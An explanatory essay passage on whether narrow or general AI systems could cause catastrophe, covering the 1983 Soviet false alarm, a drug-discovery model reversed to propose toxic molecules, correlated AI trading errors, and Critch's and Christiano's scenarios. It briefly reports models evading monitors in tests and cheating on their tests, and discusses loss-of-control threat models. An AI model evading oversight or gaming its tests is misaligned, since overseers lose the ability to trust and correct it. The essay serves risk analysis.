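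If they are right, general models, like AlphaGo, have so far been safe from a catastrophic loss of control because they lack the ability to cause one. AlphaGo will always lack that ability, but developers are working to make general models more capable, and each improvement removes some of the protection. Misbehaving models may also be getting harder to catch. Some models have evaded monitors in controlled tests, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) finds that many of the properties that monitors depend on are weakening.

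Some of the limits on ability may already be disappearing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

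## Could a narrow system cause a catastrophe?

A narrow system would struggle to escape human control, but it could contribute to a catastrophe without escaping. People could connect it to something dangerous or use it to build a weapon. Many systems could also fail at once, or slowly damage institutions until they were beyond repair. "Catastrophe" here means harm on the scale of a nuclear war or a severe pandemic, or the lasting breakdown of institutions that millions of people depend on.

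### The false alarm of 1983

One night in September 1983, a Soviet computer system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then reported several more. Its only task was to analyse satellite data for signs of launches from American missile fields. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) says the system rated its warning as highly reliable. NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* explains that the system had malfunctioned.

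Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his commanders it was a false alarm. He wasn't certain, but he had learned in training that a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and neither radar nor telescopes had confirmed an attack. Some invented numbers show why his reasoning was good. Suppose that on any given night the chance of an American attack is 1 in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 1,000. Then only about 1% of alarms are real. If one in a hundred real attacks would start with just a few missiles, and every false alarm looks like that, the chance that this alarm is real drops to about 0.01%.

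Petrov, often called the man who saved the world, had no power to order or prevent a launch. Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, told Korducki that "nobody would've pressed the button" on the basis of that warning. The alert went up the chain of command automatically. The leadership would first have issued a preliminary command, which only made it possible to transmit a launch order. They would have decided to fire only after direct evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. False alarms were fairly common, and officers had procedures for checking them.

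If Podvig is right, Petrov's judgement was one of several independent checks between the faulty warning and a war. Nobody can be sure that frightened leaders would have followed the procedure in such a tense year, but independent checks greatly reduce the risk of acting on a false alarm. A sensor that gives a false alarm one night in 1,000 will do so about every three years. Two independent sensors with that error rate will both give one on the same night about once in 2,700 years. That benefit disappears if the second check relies on the first sensor's data, as the Patriot crew's decision did in 2003.

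If a government had connected the satellite system directly to its missiles, the software fault would have started a nuclear war, and the system's narrowness would not have limited the damage. So the incident is good evidence that a narrow system can make this kind of error, but it is also evidence that the people who built the Soviet command system knew not to rely on one sensor.

A general system could lower this risk if it served only as an extra check. It could flag an attack with only a handful of missiles as implausible, as Petrov did. If it could delay a launch but never order one, its mistakes would usually be less dangerous than those of a system that could do both. Replacing the human decision-makers with a general system could raise the risk, given how often language models used nuclear weapons in Payne's simulated crises. The number of independent checks matters much more than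 how general any of the systems is.

### Expert tools in the wrong hands

In 2020 the organisers of a conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to speak about how people might misuse drug-discovery AI. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes how the company's researchers, who normally used predictions of toxicity to steer their model away from harmful molecules, reversed this part of the objective for the talk so that the model looked for toxic ones. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons and many new substances that it predicted would be more toxic than a notorious nerve agent. The researchers published the result in 2022.

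The experiment shows a weakness of fixed objectives. Whoever controls the score can reverse it, and a model that only generates and scores molecules has no way to refuse.

But the 40,000 molecules were candidates on a computer. The researchers deliberately didn't make or test any of them, or try to narrow down the list, and some of the predictions were probably wrong. Anyone who wanted a weapon would also have to obtain the ingredients, make the substance without being poisoned or caught, keep it usable and find a way to deliver it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, an expert on weapons programmes, told Scientific American that in past programmes, what seemed possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice. Chemical weapons already exist, so a lack of designs was probably not the main obstacle.

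A design tool helps with only one part of the work. Suppose an attacker has to complete four steps, and has a 10% chance of succeeding at each:

| Help available | Design | Each of the other three steps | Chance of a working weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 0.01% |
| An excellent design tool | 90% | 10% | 0.09% |
| A general assistant that helps a little with the later steps | 10% | 20% | 0.08% |
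| Both | 90% | 20% | 0.72% |

In this example, modest help with three steps benefits an attacker almost as much as near-perfect help with one, and the two together are far more dangerous than either alone. Real attackers vary widely. A skilled chemist may already have a good chance of completing the later steps, and would then gain most from the design tool.

A biological weapon could do more harm than a chemical one because a disease can spread. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a malicious expert would not need a general system to develop a new bioweapon, only a model with powerful biological abilities, and that many organisations are building such models. Helping to develop a bioweapon is the most plausible way for a narrow system to contribute to a global catastrophe. The 2022 experiment is only indirect evidence for this risk, because it involved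 chemicals and produced only predictions. A biological design would still have to work in a living organism, and turning it into a weapon would take laboratory skills that a design tool doesn't provide.

The researchers who ran the experiment suggested vetting people before giving them access to such models, and offering the models through an online service that limits what users can generate. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks regulation could be premature until someone shows that the technology makes weapons easier to develop. Vetting still seems worthwhile, because it takes little effort when a tool's legitimate users are mostly specialists. It would be much harder for a chatbot with a billion users.

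A general system probably increases the risk from people without expertise more than a narrow one does, because it can help them with more of the steps. Unlike a molecule generator, though, it can also refuse to help, unless someone has removed its safeguards.

### When many systems make the same mistake

In the flash crash, no single program had to malfunction for the market to fail. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* makes the general point that firms' collective behaviour can threaten the financial system even when each firm manages its own risks well. AI could make this worse if many firms use the same few models.

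Suppose 100 traders each rely on an AI model that has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to sell on a given day. On average, five traders sell by mistake, however many different models there are. The chance of a mass sale is very different:

| Models in use | At least 20 traders sell by mistake | At least 50 sell by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 100 models with independent errors | About 1 in 10 million | Practically zero |
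| 5 models, each used by 20 traders | 23% | 0.1% |
| 1 model used by everyone | 5% | 5% |

A regulator who tested each trader's model separately would find the same 5% error rate in all three cases. Comparing the models' answers wouldn't help much either. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* points out that when copies of a model fail together, an observer sees many agents confidently agreeing, just as when they succeed.

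In 2026, financial authorities have repeatedly warned about AI's risks to financial stability. In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that AI trading agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison (Constantin, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). In November, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised a similar concern about traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and in groups.

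Barr also warned that agents could speed up bank runs. A bank that can raise cash equal to 3% of its deposits each day will survive if a fifth of its deposits leave evenly over ten days, but will fail if they all leave in an afternoon. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reports that technical hurdles and customers' inertia make agent-driven runs unlikely any time soon.

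These warnings are about the future. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI for core trading or lending decisions, mainly because they considered it too unpredictable. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports a survey, published in October, in which 80% of the financial firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people controlled. But 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

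Caution by individual firms may not last or be enough. The committee noted in March that a firm deciding whether to use agents has little reason to consider how more fragile markets would harm everyone else. The Bank is therefore testing for "herding" that could worsen a sell-off, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). It is also helping to run simulated markets in which AI agents manage portfolios.

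General systems probably raise this risk, because a few companies supply the leading models and firms can use the same model for many jobs. Narrow programs that firms build for themselves are likely to differ more, though firms that buy from the same supplier could still share a flaw. A better understanding of the situation wouldn't necessarily help, because an agent that works for one depositor and understands bank runs perfectly has a good reason to withdraw that depositor's money before others withdraw theirs.

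#### The production web

A financial crisis can ruin many people, but governments have usually been able to repair the system afterwards. The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a failure that they couldn't repair in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It is a story about a "production web" of automated companies:

1. Companies adopt software that recommends more profitable decisions, and then let it manage their staff directly.
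2. Companies that automate less are slower and fall behind.
3. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until they no longer need anything from companies run by people.
4. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to make a legal case that they do harm.
5. People eventually agree that the companies are endangering them, but by then they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies use up resources that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water.

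Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up. Every version ends the same way because competition keeps pushing in the same direction, whoever takes each step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others carry on and the straggler rejoins them. Fixing or shutting down one company's AI might therefore change little, and Critch suggests also reducing the pressure to compete and finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another.

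The story is a weak argument about narrow systems because its software isn't narrow. It combines language with planning, resolves conflicts between employees, and eventually writes its own upgrades. An economy that could run without people would have to handle almost any problem, so the web as a whole would need general abilities even if each part were specialised.

Competition alone doesn't explain the ending either. A company whose AI served its shareholders well could join the same trades, produce just as efficiently, and spend the proceeds on things people want. For the disaster to happen, governments also have to fail to protect shared resources. Critch says they might, because countries with strict rules would lose business to countries with looser ones. That problem already exists without AI, but general systems would make it more dangerous, since only they could replace people in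 so many roles.

### Optimizing what is easy to measure

Institutions could also decay slowly because their software pursues whatever is easy to count. Consider a police force that judges its software by the number of reported crimes:

reported crimes = actual crimes × share that people report

If there are 1,000 crimes and people report half of them, the force records 500. It can reduce that to 250 by preventing 500 crimes or by discouraging half of the people who would have reported one. Both have the same effect on the score, and the second may well be easier.

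Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a future in which this happens throughout society. In it, companies manipulate their customers, police forces hide their failures, and human reasoning gradually loses its influence over where society is going. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, interpreted this as a scenario about narrow systems and criticised it in *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI*.

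Ngo's main objection is that narrow systems couldn't cause a catastrophe. Software that learns by trial and error needs feedback, so it can't easily learn which kinds of extortion lead to an arrest several months later. A system would need to plan and reason roughly as generally as people do to hide a police force's failures from journalists and researchers who are looking for them.

Ngo also doubts that the pressure to pursue simple measures is strong enough to cause a catastrophe. Politicians often ignore even well-known measures such as economic growth, and the largest technology companies have enough money in reserve that they don't have to maximize profit. People can usually see the benefits and harms of a technology and regulate it. Search engines are built around measurable targets, yet they have made information much easier to find.

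#### Christiano's correction

Christiano replied in the comments that the scenario was never meant to be about narrow systems, so citing it as a danger of narrow AI is a misreading. The systems in it understand the world in detail, and how easy a goal is to measure is separate from how narrow a system is. Ngo then wrote in a note added to the essay that he no longer fully endorsed that section, and he removed the section from another version.

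Christiano also disputed that a feed ranker meaningfully steers society. Even if Facebook's feed increases polarisation, he wrote, this is roughly like a toaster steering the world towards more toast. The feed doesn't choose posts for their long-term political effects, so improving it wouldn't necessarily make it better at polarising people. He was more concerned about A/B testing, in which a company tries two versions of a product and keeps the one that scores better. On a large enough scale and over long enough periods, this would steer the future towards whatever the company measured. Krueger and colleagues' experiment supports that distinction, since repeatedly copying the best-scoring learners produced behaviour that the learners' own training discouraged.

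Christiano and Ngo still disagreed about competition. Christiano expects organisations with easily measured goals to be more successful and so control a growing share of resources. Ngo answered that a company that maximizes this year's revenue may go bankrupt. Christiano replied that long-term profit and survival are measurable too.

Even if Christiano is right, the process could be slow. If two groups of companies start out equal and one grows 2% a year faster, it will have 73% of the total after fifty years. That leaves decades to respond, although Christiano expects AI to make change much faster. Researchers have found modest effects in social media feeds, which don't support a forecast of catastrophe.

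General systems would probably reduce everyday harm but make the worst case worse. They could reduce everyday harm because people can give them goals that are hard to measure, as in the experiment that ranked feeds by users' values. But Christiano doubts that systems trained on measurable goals will reliably learn to pursue unmeasurable ones, and models that cheat on their tests give some reason to share his doubt. A general system that pursued a bad measure could also hide the results far more effectively than a narrow one.

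### Can only general agents threaten humanity's survival?

Some people who worry about human extinction pay little attention to narrow systems, and they have a good argument for this. Killing everyone is much harder than killing many people, because survivors notice what is happening, move, hide and fight back. A system acting alone would have to keep adapting its plans to theirs. A missile-warning system that makes a terrible mistake can't go on to pursue the survivors, and most narrow systems lack nearly all the abilities needed for a loss of control.

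Transformer agrees that loss of control depends on general intelligence. In the exchange with Ngo, Christiano also accepted that reasoning by systems that aren't agents isn't concerning, but only if "agent" covers anything that steers the future. That condition makes the claim close to true by definition.

The argument that narrow systems are safer is convincing for systems that act alone, but weaker when people do the planning. Someone who wanted to start a pandemic could use a narrow biological tool for the part they couldn't do themselves, and a false alarm from a narrow system could lead two governments to fight a nuclear war. It is uncertain whether either event could kill everyone.

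Ngo therefore suggests judging advanced narrow AI largely by whether it makes great-power war, misuse or global totalitarianism more likely. Totalitarianism could be a permanent catastrophe even if nearly everyone survived. Dictators have always needed many people to watch and control the rest, and some of those people may refuse. Narrow systems that recognise faces or flag messages could replace some of the watchers. General systems could replace many more of the officials who interpret orders and run the state, which would make such a regime harder to overthrow.
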